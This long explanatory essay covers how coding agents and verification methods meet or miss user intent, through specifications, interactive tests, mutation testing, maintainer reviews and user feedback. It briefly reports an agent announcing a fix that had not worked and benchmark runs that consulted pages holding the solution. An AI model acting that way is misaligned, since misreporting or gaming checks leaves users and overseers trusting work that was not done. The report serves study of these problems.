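In the sorting table, the specification "in order" accepts the right output but rejects only one of the six wrong ones, for a score of 17%. The full specification rejects all six.

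Lahiri applied the method to 64 Dafny specifications that other researchers had labelled by hand as wrong, weak or strong. The scores mostly agreed with the labels. One exception was the specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share, which GPT-4 had written and the researchers had labelled strong. It required that every value in the output appear in both lists and that no value repeat. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right output is [4, 5], but the specification also accepts [4], [5] and an empty list because it doesn't require the output to include every shared value. Two more "strong" specifications had similar gaps.

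Three other specifications labelled strong appeared to reject correct outputs, but someone had miscopied the expected answers in the tests. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. When a specification and a test disagree, a person has to decide which is wrong, just as when a program fails a test. The value of a perfect score also depends on the quality of the tests.

Later work suggests that specifications written by AI models often accept too much. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) had models add checks to correct programs. The checks from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small and now old model, scored 0.63 for holding on the correct programs but only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions.

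Faulty code can also mislead a model that writes specifications. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models received a natural-language requirement and a program. When the program was wrong, the models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak, followed the faulty code, or failed to expose the mismatch between the code and the requirement. More elaborate prompts didn't fully solve this. The earlier experiment on tests written before and after the code found the same problem in tests.

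*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) presents a system meant to keep the specification closer to the request. It splits the request into separate requirements and records which part of the specification comes from each. When the specification fails a test, the system can repair the part responsible instead of rewriting everything.

### Asking the user about one example at a time

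Most users can't judge a page of logic, but they can often say whether one output is right. A system called TiCoder, first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), makes use of this:

1. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests from the user's request.
2. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and chooses the test on which the programs disagree most evenly.
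3. The user decides whether the test is right, wrong, or about an input that the program need not handle.
4. If the user calls the test right or wrong, TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer. It can then ask about another test.

If x programs pass a test and y fail it, TiCoder gives the test a score of

min(x, y) / max(x, y)

An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the programs agree scores 0. With an even split, either answer removes half the programs, so seven ideal questions would reduce 100 programs to one.

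One request is for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. If the user wants exactly two sequences, they say no, and TiCoder eliminates the programs that accept three.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each programmer did three tasks, one under each of the conditions in the table. In each task, the programmer had to identify the one correct program among five. In the two conditions with tests, TiCoder first removed the programs that conflicted with the programmer's answers.

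| | No tests | Judge two tests as right or wrong | Supply the right output for two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging tests clearly helped, but the gain from supplying outputs and the differences in time were too small to be statistically significant with so few people. Programmers who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to compare, which probably explains some of the improvement.

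People found it harder to supply an answer than to approve one. One test asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the right answer, 0, approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have rejected a 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A mistaken answer is a serious risk because it eliminates every correct program.

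In larger trials, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the programmer with a simulated user who always answered correctly. One right-or-wrong judgment from this user raised GPT-4-32k's success rate on the MBPP exercises from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more raised it only to 83.7%. These figures are upper limits for models that are now several generations old.

TiCoder can identify a useful test to show the user only if the candidate programs produce different results. In the earlier experiment with reworded MBPP exercises, all ten programs often implemented the same misinterpretation. Every test of such programs scores 0, so the score can't help TiCoder find one that reveals the mistake, though the user might still notice it in a test that TiCoder displays.

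### Generated conditions and real bugs

A *postcondition* is a condition that must hold whenever a function finishes. For example, the output of a sorting function must be in order. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models write postconditions for 164 Python exercises. They counted a postcondition as correct if the official solution satisfied it on every test.

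When the prompt asked for a simple condition covering one aspect of the function, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct postcondition in ten attempts for 158 of the exercises. But simple conditions caught fewer mistakes:

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 for | Correct postconditions | Faulty programs that a correct one caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The function's whole behaviour | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect of its behaviour | 77% | 52% |

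Among the simple conditions, the most common kind checked only the type of the output, such as whether it was a whole number. These caught 14% of the faulty programs that a model had written when attempting the exercise. Conditions that required part of the output to equal some expression caught 82%.

The next experiment used 525 past bugs from large Java projects. A postcondition caught a bug if the faulty code violated it and the repaired code did not. Two models each wrote postconditions with and without access to the faulty code. Together, these four combinations caught 64 of the bugs (12%), and the best one caught 47 (9%). One of the bugs caught was in a function that wraps text. The function's documentation gave the number of characters per line, and GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may be longer, which the faulty code violated.

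Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's behavior as it runs, did much worse. The researchers ran it on 101 bugs that either the AI-written postconditions or another tool, TOGA, had caught. Daikon's conditions distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code for only three bugs, and two of those conditions were wrong. In one case, Daikon inferred that a result must be close to 1.0 or 1.5, although the correct function can return many other values. Like EvoSuite, Daikon relies only on what a program does, whereas the AI models could also use the documentation, which describes what the developers wanted.

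Endres and colleagues knew which postconditions were right because they had the repaired code, which a developer hunting for unknown bugs doesn't have. In the best combination, 73% of the postconditions compiled, but only 39% held for the repaired code. Nearly half of those that compiled would therefore have raised false alarms, and someone who knew the intended behaviour would have had to identify them.

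### Where bugs remained in verified systems

A proof can also depend on false assumptions about the environment the software runs in. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and has machine-checked proofs that it does so correctly. The study found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

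| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and failed when it received part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | The program that searches for proofs crashed, and another tool reported success |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
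| The verified rules for coordinating the computers | 0 | – |

Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's proof, for example, assumed that the connecting code would deliver requests properly. Proving more about the verified part would not have made that assumption true.

The specification bug in IronFleet resembles the shop's double charge. IronFleet's code recognised a repeated request and did not carry it out a second time, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had not meant to prove that the program had this protection. The original program worked and its proof was valid, but a user would have been mistaken to rely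 on the proof as a guarantee that no request would be carried out twice.

The proofs were still valuable. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the coordination rules, which are notoriously hard to program. They found none, while users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 such bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But they also give a reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code, where a mistake goes unnoticed only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it.

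The verified zlib shows a similar pattern. A tester ran it 105 million times on automatically generated inputs, a method called *fuzzing*, and found no memory errors in the application's own code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes two problems the tester did find: a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a way to make an unverified part of the library stop working.

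Proof checkers can have bugs as well. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program get a false statement accepted as proved (Lean, 2026). The separate tool they recommend for checking untrusted proofs did not have this bug. Developers can reduce such risks by testing what a proof assumes. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that its developers proved correct and then fuzzed to check that the compiled program behaves as the proof assumes.

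### Is a specification easier to check than a program?

Critics object that proof only moves the problem into the specification, where someone still has to get every detail right and express it mathematically. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

Amrollahi and colleagues reply that a specification is easier to review than a set of tests. Reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures what people want, but the language fixes its literal meaning. With tests, they have to guess the intention from examples. A specification can also be much shorter than the program. The researchers wrote Lean specifications for six past bugs in well-known Python projects, with a median length of 28 lines. Each specification states a property covering all inputs that the repaired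 code satisfies and the faulty code violates.

These specifications are short partly because each covers only the property that the bug violated. One concerns a SymPy function that should produce only rearrangements of a list in which every element has moved. The specification requires every accepted rearrangement to be of this kind, so a function that accepted none would also meet it. The researchers left this gap deliberately because they only needed to catch one bug, but a user who took the specification for a full description would be misled.

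Experts also miss gaps in short specifications. The one for shared elements had only two conditions, and the people who labelled it strong missed the gap. The postcondition that Lahiri prints for removing duplicates is also incomplete. It requires every value in the output to appear exactly once in the input, and every value that appears exactly once in the input to appear in the output. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it accepts [1, 3, 4] but also [1, 1, 3, 4]. Still, a reader can find this gap by studying two lines and trying a few wrong outputs, and a single correction fixes it for every program that has to meet the specification. A similar gap in a large program or test suite would be much harder to find.

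The reply is therefore strongest when the result is much simpler to describe than the method of producing it. This is true of sorting, compression, and charging each of a shop's orders exactly once. A proof that the shop does this could still depend on the owner's mistaken belief about timeouts, but the assumption would be written down where someone familiar with the payment company could correct it.

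Developers can also reuse existing code instead of writing a new specification. *Pre-QED* (2026) takes the small program that feeds inputs to a library during fuzzing and proves that this program never crashes or fails one of its own checks on any input under 64 MB. The proofs cover only the ways this program calls the library, so a customer who uses the library differently gets no guarantee.

The objection is strongest for software that has to satisfy many unrelated wishes, such as an online shop's pages or Facebook's review of the year. No short specification covers everything users want from such software, and a full one might be as hard for them to read as the code. Developers can still prove a few critical properties, such as the rule about charges, but they need other ways to find out whether the rest of the software does what users wanted.

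## Checks and reviews before release

Suppose a London clinic has a coding agent write a program for booking video appointments. The program stores a booking as "12 January, 15:00" with no time zone. Its tests make bookings, read them back and check for clashes, and they all pass because the test computer and every simulated patient use London time. Then a patient staying in New York sees 15:00 and joins the call at 15:00 New York time, which is 20:00 in London, hours after the doctor left.

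The requirement is that the doctor and patient join the call at the same moment. The specification is to show everyone the stored time, which meets the requirement only if everyone is in the same time zone. Someone has to notice this fault before it can be fixed, but the fix is easy. The program can store the time zone with the time and convert the time for each reader.

Engineers have several ways to look for such faults in finished code. Each method compares two things, so it can't find a fault that affects both in the same way.

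| Method | What it compares | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement tracing | The written requirements and the tests | Requirements that nobody tested | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Acceptance tests by someone else | The product and another person's idea of the need | The developer's misreadings | Misreadings that both people share |
| Property-based testing | The results for many generated inputs and a general rule | Unusual inputs that break the rule | Faults that break no rule the tester stated |
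| Mutation testing | Test results for the program and for deliberately damaged copies | Faults that the tests would not notice | Needs that neither the program nor the tests address |
| Comparison testing | The results of two versions | Differences between the versions | Faults that both versions have |
| Review by someone who knows the product | The program and the reviewer's knowledge of its use | Needs and facts that nobody wrote down | Whatever the reviewer does not know or overlooks |

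### Tracing requirements to tests

In *requirement tracing*, engineers keep a table that links each written requirement to the tests that check it. If a requirement has no tests beside it, nobody has tested it. For Mars Polar Lander, a table that started from the whole spacecraft's requirements would have shown no test for the rule against using the touchdown readings early.

For the scheduler, the row "patients can see the time of their appointment" is linked to a test that passes. Tracing would have exposed the fault if the clinic had also written "patients can attend from abroad", because no test would have matched that row. But a link shows only that a test exists. An agent could link the second row to a test where the patient has a New York address but a computer set to London time.

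Engineers can also trace in the other direction, from what the software did back to the reason for it. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes lecture slides and other documents accessible to people with disabilities. The program had to record which accessibility requirement prompted each change to a document and what evidence supported the result. A reviewer can use such a record to question changes that serve no requirement. The record is less useful for finding requirements that should have prompted a change but didn't.

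### Acceptance tests by another author

Having someone other than the developer write the acceptance tests helps only if that person knows or notices something the developer did not. A receptionist who deals with local patients might write a test that books an appointment for 3 pm and checks that the confirmation shows 3 pm, and the scheduler passes it. A nurse who looks after students from overseas might write one in which the patient is home in New York for the holidays, in a different time zone, and the scheduler fails it.

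An acceptance test can itself be too loose or too strict. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, checked for both problems in its FrontierCode benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, wrote the tasks and the criteria for accepting a solution. Each maintainer then tried to satisfy the criteria with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and wrote a valid solution unlike the official one to see whether the criteria would reject it. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, far more than most teams could spend on one change.

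### Checking a rule on many inputs

A *property-based test* checks a general rule, called a property, on many inputs. A generator produces the inputs, and the oracle checks each result against the rule. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Python tool Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When an input breaks the rule, the tool looks for a smaller one that also breaks it, which makes it easier to see what went wrong.

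An obvious property to test in the scheduler is that reading a booking returns the time the user entered. This holds for every booking, so the test always passes. A better property is that any two people who open the same booking see the same moment, whatever their time zones. The generator must then choose a zone for each person, and almost any pair of zones with different clock times exposes the fault. But the tester can write this test only if they have already considered that the time zone can vary.

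Random inputs could also expose the fault by luck. When the clocks go back in October, the hour from 1:00 to 2:00 happens twice in London, so a stored "1:30" could mean either one. Suppose a test picks random moments from the whole year and checks that each is the same after saving and loading. If the program always uses the first 1:30, the test fails only for moments in the second of those hours. That is one hour out of the year's 8,760, so 100 random moments have about a 1% chance of including it. A tester might also dismiss the failure because the clinic is closed at that time.

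Naziri and colleagues used an AI agent to write property-based tests for ten programs that companies depend on, including the PostgreSQL database, the OpenSSH login software and the GCC compiler. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's independent reports. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136, fixed 23 and rejected three, and had not yet answered the rest. Most of the bugs were wrong results, which a tool that looks only for crashes would miss, as it would miss the fault in the scheduler, which never crashes.

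For 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. *Properties with Holes* (2026) instead derived 207 properties from seven textbook principles. Testing these properties revealed 17 previously unknown bugs in Spark and Flink, two systems for processing large amounts of data. Researchers did the testing in both studies, so the figures show that the method finds real bugs but not how much it helps a company's engineers in their daily work.

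The agent that Naziri and colleagues used comes from *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025). Its instructions include "Do not make up properties that you merely think are true." This is sensible because a failed test of an invented rule wastes a maintainer's time, and even with the instruction, the agent's developers judged only 28 of 50 sampled reports to be real bugs. But the scheduler's documentation doesn't specify any behavior for time zones, so an agent that followed the instruction would have no time zone property to test.

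A program must also expose enough information for a test to check the property. Naziri and colleagues note that a test of Cronie, a program that runs commands at set times, had to exceed one of the program's limits to reveal how it had interpreted a line of its timetable. Similarly, if a test gets only the text "15:00" from the scheduler, it can't determine which moment that text refers to.

### Damaging the program on purpose

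*Mutation testing* checks the tests. A tool makes copies of the program, each with a small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. Engineers call the copies *mutants*. If a test fails on a mutant, the tests would probably notice a real fault of that kind. If all of them pass, the mutant has survived and the tests have a gap. Here are three possible mutants of the scheduler:

- One shows every appointment an hour late. The test that expects 15:00 fails, as it should.
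- Another allows two bookings for the same doctor at 15:00 if the patients' names differ. It survives, because the tests for clashes book the same patient twice. An engineer can add a test with two patients.
- The last converts times from London time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard, before storing them and never converts them back. It survives because the tests all use dates in January, when London time and UTC are the same.

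The last mutant comes close to the real fault but doesn't expose it. An engineer could add a test with an appointment in July, when London is an hour ahead of UTC, and the mutant would fail. The original scheduler would pass, since the booking and the reading both happen on London time. To expose the fault, the engineer also has to ask what happens when the reader is in another time zone.

A simple mutation tool would probably not produce this mutant. Such tools change existing code, for example by replacing a plus with a minus, and the scheduler has no time zone code to change. Somebody would have to instruct the tool to generate faults involving time zones.

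*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for privacy faults. Given a description of a past fault, an AI model writes mutants (versions of the code with similar faults), and the system keeps those that the existing tests miss. The model then writes tests that pass on the current code and fail on a mutant. In late 2024, Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code) from products such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and it produced 571 new tests.

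Engineers reviewed 191 of the 571 tests and accepted 73%, although they considered only about 36% relevant to privacy. Many of the others covered edge cases that the engineers were glad to have tested. Of all 571 tests, 277 (49%) covered no new lines of code. A team that judged tests by coverage alone would have discarded these, although each one catches a fault that no earlier test caught.

Some mutants waste effort because they behave exactly like the original code, so no test can fail on them. Foster and colleagues inspected 381 mutants by hand and found that 36% were equivalent to the original in this way. Often the model had only added a comment labeling something as a bug. Automatic filters remove most of these equivalent mutants, and Meta's engineers review only the finished tests.

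The tests that Meta's system keeps, like EvoSuite's, all pass on the current code, so they can catch future faults but not existing ones. For the scheduler, the system might write a test that requires a New York patient to see 15:00. AI-written mutants also depend on the existing tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that a model writes subtler mutants when it can see the tests, but can exploit only the weaknesses those tests show.

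### Comparing two versions

In *comparison testing*, engineers run two versions of a program on the same inputs and investigate any difference, as researchers did with PatchDiff. They don't need stored answers, which helps when the right answer is hard to work out. In the tests that Naziri and colleagues studied, 41% of the oracles (the checks that decide whether a test passes) compared a result with another run or another implementation.

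Comparing the clinic's new scheduler with its old one won't reveal the time zone error if the old one also ignored time zones. An established calendar program would show the New York patient 10:00 instead of 15:00, but the tester would see the difference only by setting up a reader in New York. Repeating all the tests on a computer set to Tokyo time and comparing the results with London's wouldn't be enough, because every booking and every reading would then be in Tokyo and the tests would pass again.

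Meta also uses comparisons to check changes to its code before they go in. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. One way of producing them works like this:

1. An AI model reads the change, its title and its summary, and infers what the engineer intended.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong, and writes a mutant of the old version for each.
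3. It writes tests that the old version passes and a mutant fails.
4. The system runs those tests on the new version. A failure means that the change altered some behaviour, perhaps by mistake.

This method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 4.0% for a simpler method that treats the change itself as the mutant. But most changes are meant to alter the software's behavior, so many of the failures were false alarms. Automatic judges, some of them AI models, reduced the number of failures people had to review by about 70%.

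To find out whether the altered behaviour was intended, Becker and colleagues had to ask the engineers. They sent 41 of them a short message describing the change and asking whether they had meant to make it. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The engineers who received false alarms said that dismissing one took only a few minutes, which is little time to spend to prevent four serious failures. However, the team had selected high-risk changes, so the method would probably find fewer on ordinary ones.

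When a programmer repairs the scheduler, the time on the New York patient's page changes from 15:00 to 10:00, and a comparison test reports a difference. Someone who knows why the time changed has to confirm that the new version is right.

### Review by people who know the product

A reviewer may know things that no document or test contains. But a reviewer who checks only whether the scheduler's code is clear and consistent may well approve it, because storing a time without a zone makes the code short and easy to read. To catch the fault, the reviewer has to know that some patients travel and notice that the program never collects their location. A doctor may know that patients travel but need a programmer to spot the missing location, so they may need to review the program together.

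In March 2026, METR measured how often reviewers object to code that has passed its tests. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each patch, they decided whether they would accept it into the project (merge it) or ask for changes. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

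The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but maintainers accepted only about 68% of them in METR's study. Evidently, reviewers disagree with one another or their standards have changed. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment.

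The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the measured rate. These uncertainties are too small to account for the whole gap, but they make its exact size doubtful.

#### Why the maintainers rejected patches

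METR asked the maintainers for the main reason behind each rejection. The examples in the table apply METR's categories to the scheduler.

| Reason | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch does not solve the problem, or has bugs | A patch for patients abroad still shows them the wrong time |
| Breaks other code | The patch solves the problem but damages something else | Patients abroad see the right time, but reminders stop |
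| Code quality | The patch is wordy, or ignores the project's standards | Everything works, but six files contain the same time conversion |

Only the first two concern what the software does, so the 24 points do not measure how often the agents failed to do what users wanted. Code quality matters to the people who later have to change the code. In an open-source project those people are the maintainers, so readable code is one of their requirements. A clinic would notice bad code only later, when repairs were slower and riskier.

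The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that more patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected the additional ones for their quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

#### How far the result reaches

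METR does not conclude that agents cannot satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually receive comments and revise the work. METR also expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The changes were also small, with human patches averaging about 17 lines. One condition favoured the agents, because METR told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests.

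METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where acceptable work had failed the tests. Since OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, 27 issues are too few to show whether the assumption holds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, came out in September 2025, and much stronger models have replaced it. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that, judged by the tests, the model could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but judged by the maintainers, it could complete half of those that take about eight minutes. METR considers these estimates less stable because few of the benchmark's tasks are that long or that short.

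A LessWrong post, *Are LLMs not getting better*, reanalysed METR's data and argued that merge rates had not risen over the later part of the period. A flat line did fit slightly better than a rising one, but five models are hardly enough to distinguish no progress from slow progress, and the data don't cover models released since.

### Later work on merging

FrontierCode addresses the same question as METR's study but does not replicate it. Its maintainers divided their criteria into *blockers*, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important quality criteria. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. When Lu and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Several stronger models have come out since.

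Some blockers concern code that works correctly. In one task, the agent had to write a helper function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see no difference, but the maintainer treated this as a blocker because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line of those warnings.

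FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the old code. They have to fail there, or they can't have detected the problem the agent was supposed to fix. This amounts to mutation testing with a real fault. The research group Epoch AI reports in *FrontierCode 1.1* that the newer version gives a score of zero to runs flagged for consulting web pages that contain the solution.

Maintainers cannot turn all of their judgement into criteria like these. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined why maintainers dismiss some proposed changes as "AI slop". Automatic filters could detect some of the signs, but many of the reasons were subjective, such as finding a change pointless. A pointless change can pass every test because it may do exactly what it is described as doing.

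#### Merged by their own authors

Counting merges on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, would be much cheaper than paying maintainers for reviews. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) counted merges when a US government directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of the model's users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to the stronger model raised the share of changes merged within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

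This is weak evidence that higher test scores bring no practical benefit. Before Claude Fable 5 came out, these developers were already merging about 93% of their changes within a week, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. Hua also examined 2,019 of the proposed changes and found that the developer who proposed the change had also merged it in 95% of cases, and that 90% of the changes had no approval from any other account. The median time from proposing a change to merging it was under half an hour. A merge of this kind shows that the developer was willing to accept the code, but not whether they tested it thoroughly or hardly looked at it.

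The maintainers in METR's study reviewed code for projects they were responsible for, without knowing who had written it. The two studies therefore measure different things, and a high merge rate on GitHub does not contradict METR's result.

### What one expert still had to judge

In the case study by Davis and colleagues, one of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks in 2026 directing Claude to build the program that makes documents accessible, and read almost none of the code. The program came to 420,000 lines, with another 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for the professor's salary and $2,000 for the Claude subscriptions.

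The professor set the goals and acceptance criteria, chose the overall design and decided when to release. The hardest decisions came when something went wrong. An isolated mistake needed only a repair, but one that would keep recurring needed a new automatic check or a design change that made it impossible. Claude did not suggest such measures at first, but it began to propose plausible ones once the project contained many examples.

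Agents were not always good at checking other agents' work. The professor first had a group of them inspect the code for violations of the design. As the program grew, it became too large for one agent to read at once, and the inspections were expensive and inconsistent. The professor replaced the inspections, part by part, with fixed programs that apply the same rules every time. By the end, the project had 577 custom code checks and over 300 property-based tests.

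It was still unsettled what "accessible" should mean. People at several institutions tried the program, and some found documents that had passed the standard accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning. A simple checker can confirm that a diagram has a text description, but not that a blind student would understand the diagram from that description. The professor then replaced the outside checkers with a custom set based more closely on the accessibility standard, which covers many points of meaning that the outside checkers don't test. The users' complaints also revealed requirements that had not come up at the professor's own university.

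The study covers one person, who had 16 years of experience, used one company's tools and helped to interpret the results. The professor later applied the same lessons to two smaller projects and made faster progress at the start, but new kinds of failure still appeared. A less experienced person might not recognise which failures matter.

AI models are improving quickly, but it is uncertain whether they could take over this work. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Both tasks are very different from judging a clinic's software, but all three lack an answer that a computer can check.

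The professor's method depends on failures that someone can see. Work went into the program if nobody noticed a problem, and each new check was added only after something had failed. With this method, the clinic's scheduler would have been released with all its tests passing, and the check for time zones would have been added after the first missed appointment.

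## What use by real people reveals

The clinic's scheduler passed every test, and the first sign of its time zone fault was a missed appointment. Some requirements become clear only through use, because people often recognise a fault they could not have described beforehand. A doctor may never think to ask for larger buttons, but will notice at once when a tap cancels the wrong appointment. Real data also contain cases nobody imagined, such as a patient with only one name or a family that shares an email address.

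A new system also changes how people work. When patients booked by phone, the receptionist could hear which of them needed an interpreter. Nobody listed this as a requirement for online booking, because receptionists had always handled it during the call. Easterbrook observes that delivering a system inevitably changes the problem it was built to solve. Developers who freeze the requirements at the start may therefore deliver something useless, but if they write nothing down, they may never settle on a useful product.

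### Prototypes and observed trials

A *prototype* is a rough version that people can try before anyone relies on it. According to Easterbrook, seeing one usually makes users think of many new things the system should do. Developers hear these requests early, when changes are easy to make and no real appointment is at risk. But a prototype usually contains invented data, and people try it without real work to do, so they can miss problems. For example, a patient in London who clicks through a mock booking page will see nothing wrong with "15:00".

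A written plan can also serve as a prototype. Some coding agents can plan a change and wait for approval before editing anything. In the SWE-chat records, leaving this planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, although it made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. The pause makes it easy to interrupt, but the plan also gives users something to react to before any code changes.

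In an *observed trial*, a few people do their own work with the program while a developer watches. The developer can see hesitations and workarounds that users might never report, such as a nurse copying each appointment onto paper. But people may take more care when watched, and a short trial can end before they form habits. A small trial can also miss whole groups of users, such as patients who are abroad.

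### Corrections in real coding sessions

A user who reviews a coding agent's work and replies is also testing it. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work, or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in roughly another 4%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing.

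The researchers also grouped some of the messages into 20 topics. Work on user interfaces tied for the most pushback, at 74%. One likely reason is that users can easily see faults in an interface, whereas a payment module can be wrong without any visible sign. A lower rate of complaints about other work is therefore weak evidence that the agents did it better.

Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake, because the category of corrections includes users who changed their minds. The counts are also approximate because an AI model classified the messages. In a check against 100 human labels, the model was right about whether a message was pushback 79% of the time.

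To compare agents, researchers need to give them the same user. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, turned 109 recorded sessions, many of them from SWE-chat, into repeatable tasks. An AI model plays the original user. After each of the agent's turns, it either stays silent or sends a message based on what that user wanted. The researchers then calculate

corrections = explicit corrections + 0.2 × hints

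where a hint expresses doubt without saying that anything is wrong. New requests don't count.

Even Claude Opus 4.8, which needed the fewest corrections of the seven models, averaged 1.38 per task and succeeded in 63% of its runs. Newer models have since overtaken it. MiniMax-2.7 needed the most, 2.17 per task, and succeeded in 40%. Across all seven, the correlation between corrections and success was −0.92, though some correlation is almost unavoidable because the same mistakes cause both corrections and failures.

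The simulated user was fairly convincing. When four people compared simulated and real conversations, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it could read only text, so it could not notice a badly placed button. Wu and colleagues also chose tasks with clear goals and measurable results, which leaves out much of what people discover by using a product.

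### Repair over several rounds

*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents use such feedback. Each of its 50 tasks starts with a vague request, such as one for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. Each task also has a detailed specification that the agent never sees. After the agent builds the site, GPT-5.4 operates it in a browser, checks it against tests based on the specification, and describes the failures in ordinary language. The agent then revises the site.

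The table shows results for five of the models. Difficult tests count more toward the scores, and a project is complete only if it passes all of its tests, about 16 on average.

| Model | Tests passed after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Projects complete after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 82.1% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 44.3% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 50% |
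| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.2% | 61.1% | 72.9% | 24% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 26.9% | 44.7% | 53.7% | 14% |

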